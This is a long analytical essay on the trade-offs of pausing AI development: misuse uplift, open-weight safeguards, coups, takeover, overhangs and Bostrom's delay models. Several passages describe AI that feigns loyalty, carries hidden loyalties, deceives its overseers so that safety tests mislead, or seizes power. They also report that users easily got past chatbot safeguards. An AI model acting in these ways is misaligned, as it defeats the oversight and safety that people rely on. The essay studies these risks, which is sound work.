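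LLMs already helped novices a great deal in 2025 with biology tasks done on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

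Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because trained scientists already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used its chatbot, Claude, for biology research that could have worrying uses. Anthropic blocked the conversations, but Gounder objects that it did so voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

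The evidence on cyberattacks is more about how quickly dangerous abilities spread. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that strong hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model will reach other companies and eventually open models, at which point a smaller and less expert group could attack important digital infrastructure. This forecast has no measured success rate, but it is plausible because open-weight models were only six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026.

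### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Anthropic could block those conversations because it controls the computers Claude runs on. The developer of an open-weight model can't block conversations with downloaded copies, so any protection has to be in the model itself.

Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore gets past the safeguard even if nobody tampers with the model.

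Tampering is the bigger problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that people who download an open model can modify it however they like, including by training it to stop refusing. The paper instead tests removing text about biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learns the material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

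The models in that experiment had only 6.9 billion parameters, about one seventieth as many as Beam, so the method may not work as well on the largest models. A large model might infer some of what the filter removed, and a user could give it the missing documents. Still, filtering is a cheap precaution and a concrete example of what "due care" could require. A company that releases a powerful open model without trying anything of the kind is careless in the ordinary sense, and an attack that depended on its model would fit the reduction claim well. Filtering won't help against a builder who wants the dangerous knowledge in the model.

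### How restraint could cede ground to authoritarian states

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, describes several ways restraint could help an authoritarian state overtake democracies. Democracies might regulate their companies while authoritarian states do not regulate theirs. An international slowdown might give states that are behind more time to catch up. In the worst case, an authoritarian state would gain permanent military and economic dominance.

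A well-run agreement could also expose the leader's secrets. If an international body had to approve each new step in AI development, an American company would have to show the body how its next system works to prove that it was safe. Some of the officials might be Chinese or secretly working for China, so the United States would have to assume that the methods would leak. Carlsmith thinks this is much less of a problem within a single country, where companies can submit secrets to a neutral regulator.

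Carlsmith accepts that restraint could in principle freeze everyone's relative position, but expects real agreements to cost the leading democracies some or all of their lead. A complete stop would avoid the need to share secrets for approval, but it would leave no way to approve AI that had become safe, so it could easily go on too long. It would also be hard to check, which would favour anyone who cheated. Inspectors can look for new data centres, but a secret team improving algorithms on existing chips is much harder to find.

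Another reply is that no government could control superintelligence, so an authoritarian state that built it would lose power along with everyone else. If no developer could control it, however careful, then restraint on superintelligence is hardly overcautious. The reply can succeed in a case of overcaution only if alignment is possible but the authoritarian state skips the necessary work. The state's AI is then misaligned, and the catastrophe happens because a less careful developer builds superintelligence first, but a state that did the work would still be a threat.

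The two kinds of catastrophe can also occur in sequence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, considers someone who seizes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the study, thinks an attempted coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power, since the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

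### Whether human rule could be as bad as AI rule

Some people accept that restraint could lead to a permanent dictatorship but regard this as a much smaller loss than extinction. Even if they are right, a pause that makes dictatorship more likely can do more harm than good. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would destroy a share *k* of the value of humanity's future. A pause that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by three does net harm whenever *k* is more than a third. An overcautious pause adds little safety by definition, so *k* may not have to be large for the pause to do net harm.

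Tom Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world by itself would be less bad than a person or small group doing so using AI. He argues that evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers train AI to be helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He also expects an AI that could seize power to be very competent and to avoid disastrous blunders.

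A fair comparison should consider only the people and AI systems that would seize power, and they are probably worse than average. An AI takeover would show that training had failed, though Davidson argues that it would have failed mainly to make the AI accept human control, and that the AI might still have absorbed many decent values. The people most willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and some might be vengeful or sadistic. If sadists were in charge, the future could be worse than no future at all, which would make *k* greater than 1.

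Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. We know roughly what people value but much less about what future AI will value. Its training may increasingly consist of automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and an AI trained this way might use the future for things people would find nearly worthless. A human ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would also have less reason to mistreat anyone. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that various people on the forum had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

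Davidson's case depends heavily on how pleasant the AI systems of early 2025 were, and good behaviour in a system that can't seize power is weak evidence of how one that can would behave. The essay also doesn't compare tyranny with extinction directly, because an AI that took over might leave people alive. But it undermines the assumption that control by any human is much better than losing control to an AI.

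### Seizing power at home

The argument about ceding ground assumes that advanced AI is safer if a democracy controls it. In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is neither American nor Chinese asks what justifies this assumption and what life would be like for a non-citizen under AI controlled by the US or Chinese government.

Democracies may also stop being democratic. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a takeover by a few people within a democracy separately from a worldwide shift towards authoritarianism. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader could remove this check by replacing them with personally loyal AI. The head of an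 AI company might build a secret loyalty into its systems, which could pass it on to later generations of AI and eventually to military robots. A few people with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

Aligned AI would be enough for all of this, and the danger increases if one project is far ahead of its competitors. A democracy that raced to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival could therefore make a coup at home more likely. Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the leading country could end up controlling the rest of the world, possibly indefinitely, because that country might come to dominate the others. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher interviewed by Qureshi, thinks power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup, since checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed may fail against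 vast AI workforces.

This weakens the case against restraint but doesn't remove it, because going slowly still risks ceding ground even if going fast risks a coup at home. Forethought's remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the best systems, and a pause would give governments time to adopt them. Carlsmith cautions that although technical knowledge rarely gets worse during a pause, power could easily become more concentrated.

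### Whether moving faster would have prevented the misuse

Overcaution is partly to blame for a case of misuse only if the cautious actor could have prevented it by moving faster. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023) argues that a developer that mainly fears misuse, and thinks itself more ethical than its rivals, has reason to race to build a powerful defensive AI before weaker systems let large numbers of people build weapons. A developer that mainly fears accidents has reason to slow down, because haste leaves no time to understand the system.

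In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a developer who believes that racing adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future. He wrote that calling the race suicidal would not persuade such a developer, though he considered a 10% risk of AI takeover plainly unacceptable. The case for racing is strongest for an overcautious developer, because moving faster adds even less risk. However, simeon_c expects the defensive AI to work through worldwide deterrence and surveillance, which could become a means of permanent control.

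How much a careful developer would help by moving faster depends on whether its followers' progress depends on its own. Suppose the developer would have defensive tools ready in January, and an open model would give attackers matching tools in July. A needless twelve-month pause delays the defences until the following January. If the open model still arrives in July, attackers have six months without serious opposition. But if its makers rely on copying the leader, their model will be late too, and the defenders may keep most of their head start. Moving faster would then mostly bring both dates forward.

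A head start also helps only if people act on it. Defenders who find software flaws first can fix them before anyone attacks, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to do this. But if maintainers can't keep up with the reports, a faster model would mainly add to their backlog. Biological defence depends even more on measures outside computing, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Carlsmith worries that biological defences may not keep up as AI spreads dangerous abilities, and notes that this is a reason to pause earlier if there is a pause at all.

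A democracy that develops stronger AI first might be able to deter an authoritarian state from trying to dominate the world. Its lead would help the people already living under that state much less, because a government with obedient AI can make its rule permanent within its own borders even if its AI is a year behind. The democracy could prevent this only by denying that government the technology or overthrowing it.

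## A pause that makes the cautious actor's own later AI more dangerous

An actor that pauses AI development usually means to resume it, and the system it builds afterwards may be more dangerous than the one it would have built without pausing. A resulting catastrophe would come from misaligned AI, as the reduction claim requires, but the cautious actor would have built that AI itself.

### How an overhang builds up

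In debates about pausing, "overhang" usually means the gap between the largest training run developers have done and the largest they could do if the law allowed it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in an older sense, for a situation where there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when somebody first works out the software, so one system could quickly become a great many.

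A three-year ban on larger training runs could leave everything else unrestricted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If chip-making and budgets stayed on that trend, developers could use 125 times as much compute when the ban ended as when it began. Without the ban, they would have made the same increase in steps, giving researchers many intermediate models to study.

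However, most of the fivefold growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys rises only 49% a year. Developers who had only their old budgets when the ban ended could train with 3.3 times as much compute as before.

A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post that plays down the danger, reached a far larger figure for a three-year pause. The commenter multiplied factors of 64 for better chips, 64 for better algorithms and 8 for higher spending to get about 32,000. For chips, the commenter assumed three new generations of graphics card in three years, each four times as fast as the last. Epoch AI's rate for chips would still give a total of about 1,700.

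If developers could use new algorithms on training runs below the legal limit, the permitted models would improve during the ban, and people would get used to them. Only the improvements that nobody had been able to use would then add to the jump.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models how quickly a lab could use up an overhang. In the model, progress depends on the lab's accumulated research capacity, and compute keeps growing during a pause. If compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the pause lasts *P* years, the lab reaches a milestone log(*g*^*t* + *g*^*P* − 1) / log *g* years after the pause began, where *t* is the number of years it would have taken without the pause. With fivefold annual growth and a three-year pause, the lab would need about a week after restarting to make the progress it would have made in the first year of the pause, and about five months to make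 all three years' worth.

Researchers would then have five months, instead of three years, to find faults in each generation of models before the next one arrived. Bostrom adds that the world would have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. Banks, for example, would face very good AI fraud without ever having dealt with moderately good AI fraud.

*Risk Ceilings* assumes that danger accumulates with time spent at each level of capability, so speed isn't always harmful in its model. A lab that passes through the dangerous levels faster spends less time exposed, and this reduction can exceed the exposure that the pause added. The worry about overhangs makes sense only if a month with a poorly understood system is considerably more dangerous than a month with a familiar one. That seems likely if safety depends on studying each system before building the next.

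### Whether developers could catch up

*Against argument from overhang risk* mainly argues that a pause would slow almost everything that progress depends on. Chip companies would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and researchers would get less money. Some of the missed work also has to be done in sequence, so developers could not do it all at once when the pause ended. The post adds that an overhang wastes time only if developers use it up faster than they would otherwise have passed through the last stage before superintelligence. If both would take two years, safety researchers lose no time.

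Commenters replied that a ban would probably cover only the largest training runs and people would keep buying chips to run existing models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* supports them for now, since the ban would not directly affect most buyers of AI chips. Epoch AI also thinks the top labs may have a much larger share of AI compute within a few years, and a ban would then reduce demand for chips much more. If builders stopped work on the biggest data centres, developers would also have to wait for new ones, which take about two years to build.

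During a pause, a developer can stockpile chips more easily than experience. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a very large training run would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. The five-month figure doesn't account for this, so it is best read as a lower limit on the time needed to catch up.

History offers little support for the idea of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, as the Second World War interrupted the contest, but engineers went on improving aircraft engines. There was little further progress until 1963, when cars with jet engines began to break the record rapidly. Even with jet engines, the records didn't quite return to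 the old trend.

The researcher concluded that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one, partly because governments rarely lift a ban completely and because investors and skilled people move elsewhere. This is a good reason not to assume a sudden jump by default. But an overhang requires an outside interruption and an important input that keeps improving quickly, and probably few technologies have had both. The compute available for AI has also been growing much faster than engines ever improved.

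Even if developers could catch up, governments could make them do so gradually. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises over time. If the ceiling rose tenfold a year, developers would take about two years to reach runs 125 times as large. Carlsmith prefers checks at every new level of capability to a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. But a gradual restart needs an authority that still has power when the ban ends. If a court strikes down the law, or the law expires and the legislature doesn't renew it, there may be no ceiling at all.

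*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower and finds that pausing can be far safer than racing, even though compute keeps growing. In its baseline, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if they race and 6.7% if both keep to a 24-month pause, although the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. They also describe a case where a pause is badly needed. When a pause is overcautious, there is much less danger to remove, and the pause could more easily increase the danger overall.

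### Safety research before and after the dangerous system exists

A pause can also come when safety researchers can't make good use of it. Bostrom divides safety research into two phases, before and after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous. In the first phase, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and developing theory, but they don't yet know what design the dangerous system will have. Once it exists, they can test it in confined conditions, increase its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Once the easy problems are solved, he expects moderate progress for several years and very slow progress after that.

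To see how much the timing matters, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system first exists. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, (1 − *g*)^*t* of the original risk is left after *t* years. The stages below are Bostrom's, but the rates are illustrative.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Varies | 10% | 20% |
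| Very fast progress | 3 months | 90% | 11.2% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Moderate progress | 4 years | 10% | 3.7% |
| Very slow progress | Next 10 years | 1% | 3.3% |

A 15-month pause after the system exists reduces the risk from 20% to 5.6%. An extra 15 months of research beforehand would reduce it only to 17.5%, and matching the late pause would take about twelve extra years. This is why Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then slowing down before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

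Bostrom's reasoning is plausible, but he assumes the pattern of progress instead of measuring it. The burst would be smaller if today's systems already resembled the dangerous one closely enough for researchers to do most of the work now. In *We’re Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the AI of 2023. He also thinks good information security could take years to build, and having the dangerous system wouldn't speed that up much. If thieves could copy the system on its first day, the security work would have to be done before then.

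The burst might also never happen if the system deceived its overseers well enough to make the tests misleading, or if it was too dangerous to study. In either case, an early pause would be worth relatively more. An overhang could also shorten the burst, since a lab whose models improved every week would have little time to study any one of them.

### Pauses that use up the will to pause

On the figures in the table, an early pause reduces the risk slightly if the late one still happens. A 15-month pause before the system exists and another afterwards would lower the risk to 4.9%, compared with 5.6% for the late pause alone. But if the early pause made the late one politically impossible, the risk would be 17.5%. The early pause therefore increases the overall risk if it has more than about a 5.5% chance of preventing the late one.

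Bostrom lists two ways this could happen. People who pause too early may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again. Or governments may ignore calls for a pause, and the people who made those calls may lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. The public would find it hard to tell a pointless pause from a successful one, since no catastrophe happens in either case.

Karnofsky describes a badly designed pause that bans large training runs for a while but allows better algorithms, more hardware and improvements to existing models. The pause might end because developers find a way of scaling up that the ban doesn't cover, governments accept safety measures that look good but are insufficient, or people come to feel that the pause's advocates had "cried wolf". Progress could then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had been no pause.

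The historical evidence that an early pause prevents later ones is weak. Scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year. Regulators later relaxed some of the guidelines, but AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before the halt, so a temporary stop made lasting caution easier. Prohibition in the United States ended in complete repeal after 13 years, which is closer to what Karnofsky fears. But it took a familiar product away from millions of people and was not a precaution against a future disaster. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 came about a month apart, but they were too short to show whether people lose patience with repeated pauses.

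People may also turn against a correct warning. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how half of the public became more sceptical about human-caused climate change as the evidence and expert opinion converged. Polarisation could therefore weaken support for a later pause even if nobody had raised a false alarm, so advocates can't avoid the danger just by waiting for better evidence. If the break-even point is anywhere near 5.5%, even a fairly small chance of a backlash matters.

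### The same routes with no rival

These problems can arise without a less careful actor. Suppose only a single worldwide project could build advanced AI. If it paused needlessly for three years while chip-making continued, it would still have an overhang at the end. If it paused before it had a dangerous system to study, and its funders then refused a second pause, it would still miss the most productive months of safety research. Removing everyone else's AI prevents neither catastrophe, so the reduction claim is false in both cases.

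Rivals make these outcomes more likely, because a project with no competitors has less reason to hurry when it restarts. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests several ways a ban could end suddenly. One is fear of a foreign adversary, but others, such as an expiry date, a court ruling or a change of mind by the government, don't require a rival. In one of Bostrom's more extreme cases, however, a pause lasts until ordinary home computers can run dangerous models. A great many people could then build them, and the catastrophe might well come from one of the less careful builders.

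### Whether the restart is the real mistake

A defender can reply that the project itself was still undercautious when it restarted. Restarting too fast is undercautious even if it is an honest mistake, and a slower restart might have prevented the catastrophe. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time, so a project could easily launch too early while believing it was being careful.

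This reply is often correct, but it replaces the claim that less careful actors are to blame with the weaker claim that somebody, perhaps the overcautious actor itself, was undercautious at some point. That offers a careful government little comfort, since its own excessive caution may cause its later carelessness.

Even the weaker claim has exceptions. Suppose a needless pause deprived researchers of experience with weaker systems, so that the risk from launching levelled off at 3.3% instead of 2%, and further research lowered it by only 0.03 percentage points a year. Carlsmith's rough figure for background risk is 0.1 points a year, so on the impersonal view waiting any longer would do more harm than good. The project would be right to launch despite a 3.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Part of that chance would be due to the pause, although nobody had been undercautious.

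Where the restart was careless, the pause may have made that carelessness more likely. If a needless pause has a 30% chance of leading to a rushed restart, and rushing raises the risk from 2% to 10%, the pause adds 2.4 percentage points of risk on average. A government deciding whether to pause has to count that added risk against pausing, unless it can ensure a gradual restart.

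## Lives lost while cures are delayed

If a project with no rivals pauses needlessly and restarts slowly, the medicines its superintelligence develops will arrive late, even if the superintelligence works perfectly. By then, heart disease, cancer and old age will have killed people whom those medicines would have saved. No AI causes these deaths, so the reduction claim is false for them.

Bostrom makes such deaths his main argument against a long delay. He says about 170,000 people die each day, which roughly matches Carlsmith's yearly figure. Some people think that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

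### Which deaths a delay would cause

A ten-year delay would not cause all of the 600 million or so deaths that happened during it, because superintelligence wouldn't cure everyone on the day it arrived. If it arrived in 2030, its treatments might take until 2040 to reach most patients. A five-year pause would move those dates to 2035 and 2045. People who die between 2030 and 2040 would die in either case. The pause would cause the deaths between 2040 and 2045 from conditions that doctors could otherwise have cured by then.

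Slow trials therefore change which people die because of a delay more than they change how many die. The number of deaths a delay causes is roughly its length in years, times the deaths per year, times the share of those deaths that the new treatments would prevent.

That share is very uncertain. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Among 8 billion people, this would leave about 6 million deaths a year and prevent about 54 million, so a ten-year delay would mean more than 500 million additional deaths. A cure for cancer alone would prevent at most about 10 million deaths a year, and many of the people it saved would be old and likely to die of something else soon afterwards. Nearly five million of the people who die each year are children under five, and existing medicine could have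 saved most of them, so preventing these deaths depends more on clinics and money than on new drugs.

Testing could also be the bottleneck. If researchers had more promising drugs than hospitals could test, better AI would mostly add to the backlog of untested drugs. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but the United States didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took almost all of that time, even though governments were spending heavily to speed them up. A treatment for ageing would probably take longer to test, since researchers would have to wait to see whether volunteers stayed healthy. Approved treatments can also spread slowly. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 but took roughly a decade more to reach millions of patients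 in Africa.

Bostrom accepts that AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach the whole world. He is more optimistic about superintelligence, and in his models the death rate falls as soon as it launches. This immediate fall is an assumption about a technology that doesn't exist, and no AI so far has visibly lowered the world's death rate.

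The number of lives lost also depends on what the pause covers. A ban on the most powerful general systems could leave researchers free to use specialised AI for drug discovery. The lives lost to the ban would then be only those that superintelligence could have saved but specialised AI could not.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average living person has 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes a constant yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

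The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. One commenter on the paper asked why we should assume everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did and the rest still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%.

Another commenter objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so the same arithmetic supports killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives, which most people would find monstrous. The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

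Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% to be an acceptable risk. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether a thousandth year of life is worth as much as a fiftieth. He also thinks that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. This is a fair defence of the simple model, but launching is still the better choice in some of his more realistic models at a risk of about 20%, so the commenter's objection also applies to them, though at a lower level of risk.

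The comparison is also between launching now and never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban but doesn't help decide whether a pause should last one year or twenty.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where:

- t* is the best delay in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.
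- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40, or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or 0.000714.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, r = −ln(1 − *g*), so a 10% yearly fall gives r = 0.105.

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. The two effects balance when the remaining risk equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which here is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Risk falls to that level in about 8 months if it starts at 20%, and in about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If it is already below 18.6%, any delay shortens life expectancy, and the formula gives a negative waiting time, which means the launch should be immediate.

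Bostrom's results for other rates of progress are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. Waiting is usually pointless if the risk falls very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it falls very fast. If progress in reducing it instead comes in a burst once the system exists, the best pause after that point is usually between a few months and a few years.

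Some commenters complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one thought that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. But the number has little effect on the best delay when safety improves by 10% a year. Even if people never died after a successful launch, the best delay would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1 with an initial risk of 50%, and from 8 months to 5 with an initial risk of 20%. The best delay also changes little if treatments are slow to arrive. If they took ten years to arrive after launch, and then worked all at once, the 8-month delay would become 9 months.

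### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year greatly reduces the value of living for 1,400 years, which makes the gamble less attractive. The best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 when it is 50%. The change is much greater if safety research is slow. When an initial risk of 50% falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

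Discounting can also shorten the best delay. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it to begin sooner. Bostrom considers a case in which it would be twice as good, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The best delay is then 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, but 5.7 years at 5%.

Risk aversion favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. To represent this, Bostrom makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a rate from health economics research. The table adds these changes one at a time, with risk falling by 10% a year.

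| Model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Timing model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With life after launch also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even in the last row, people launch when the chance of extinction is 18% or 21%. Risk aversion delays the launch, but not until the risk falls to a level most of them would call low.

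### Too many early deaths in the model

A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. The model uses this rate because it assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die this year. But most people alive today will die several decades from now, so a short delay would cause far fewer deaths among them than the model implies.

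Correcting this lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost nine years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 8%. This assumes an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. It also assumes that 0.75% of existing people die in the first year, which is the actual rate, and that the rate rises by 0.025 percentage points a year as they get older. The rest of the timing model is unchanged. The assumed rise is approximate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact size. The eight-month result supports Bostrom's advice not to focus too much on his exact numbers.

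The average also leaves out conflicts between people's interests. In the original model, someone with ten years left would want to launch immediately at a risk of 20%, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait about four years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that the best launch date is earlier if policy gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

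Someone could reply that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so younger people's interests should come first. Bostrom doubts that people would feel this way if old age no longer meant illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

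### Cures without superintelligence

Medicine might also cure ageing without superintelligence. One commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a cure. Halving the death rate in his timing model, from 2.5% to 1.25%, lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 6.6 years when the initial risk is 20%, so even a modest chance of a cure could affect the best delay.

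Bostrom agrees that progress against aging could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today would live to benefit. He also models a sudden fall in mortality once the dangerous system exists, and finds that the best pauses become longer, though not dramatically. In that model, waiting has limited value partly because most safety progress happens early and partly because the model discounts the future.

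In the comments, Bostrom added that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Commenters also suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

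These replies explain why he doesn't expect a breakthrough soon, but the commenter's complaint still stands because the main results include no estimate of the chance of one. This omission may overstate the harm of delay, but delay would still be harmful, since some people would die before the slower research succeeded.

### What people want besides a longer life

Bostrom's models measure only how long people live and how good their lives are. One critic in the comments objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

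Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better. He did not offer a similar answer about wanting the world not to end, saying this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

Haggstrom considers that omission serious. He is an existing person who cares about future generations, yet the calculation leaves out that preference. He expects that most people would not accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He calls it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't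 mention consent.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery might seem to invite this objection, since surgeons need their patients' permission. When a commenter suggested that the paper leaves the decision to a social planner, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the risks can help them make it. That is a reasonable use for the analysis, but a patient who refuses surgery mainly affects themselves, whereas everyone would have to live with the same decision about superintelligence, whether or not they wanted to launch it.

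Haggstrom also calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies readers may draw from the paper. Bostrom said in the comments that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible ethical view, and thinks the implications of each part are worth working out. When the critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

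Some commenters defended the paper's focus. One argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, citing falling birth rates and governments' modest efforts against climate change. The commenter also mentioned a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another wrote that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people, including readers' own parents, and that longtermists avoid giving this enough weight.

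An opponent replied that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. The example is a good test because nobody in it dies early. If it seems terrible, then people care about humanity's survival for reasons other than how long individuals live. The survey and the birth rates suggest only that this concern is weaker than people's concern for those around them.

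Even a weak concern for future generations could justify a much longer wait. One commenter reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy out of such concern. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

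### The case for waiting millions of years

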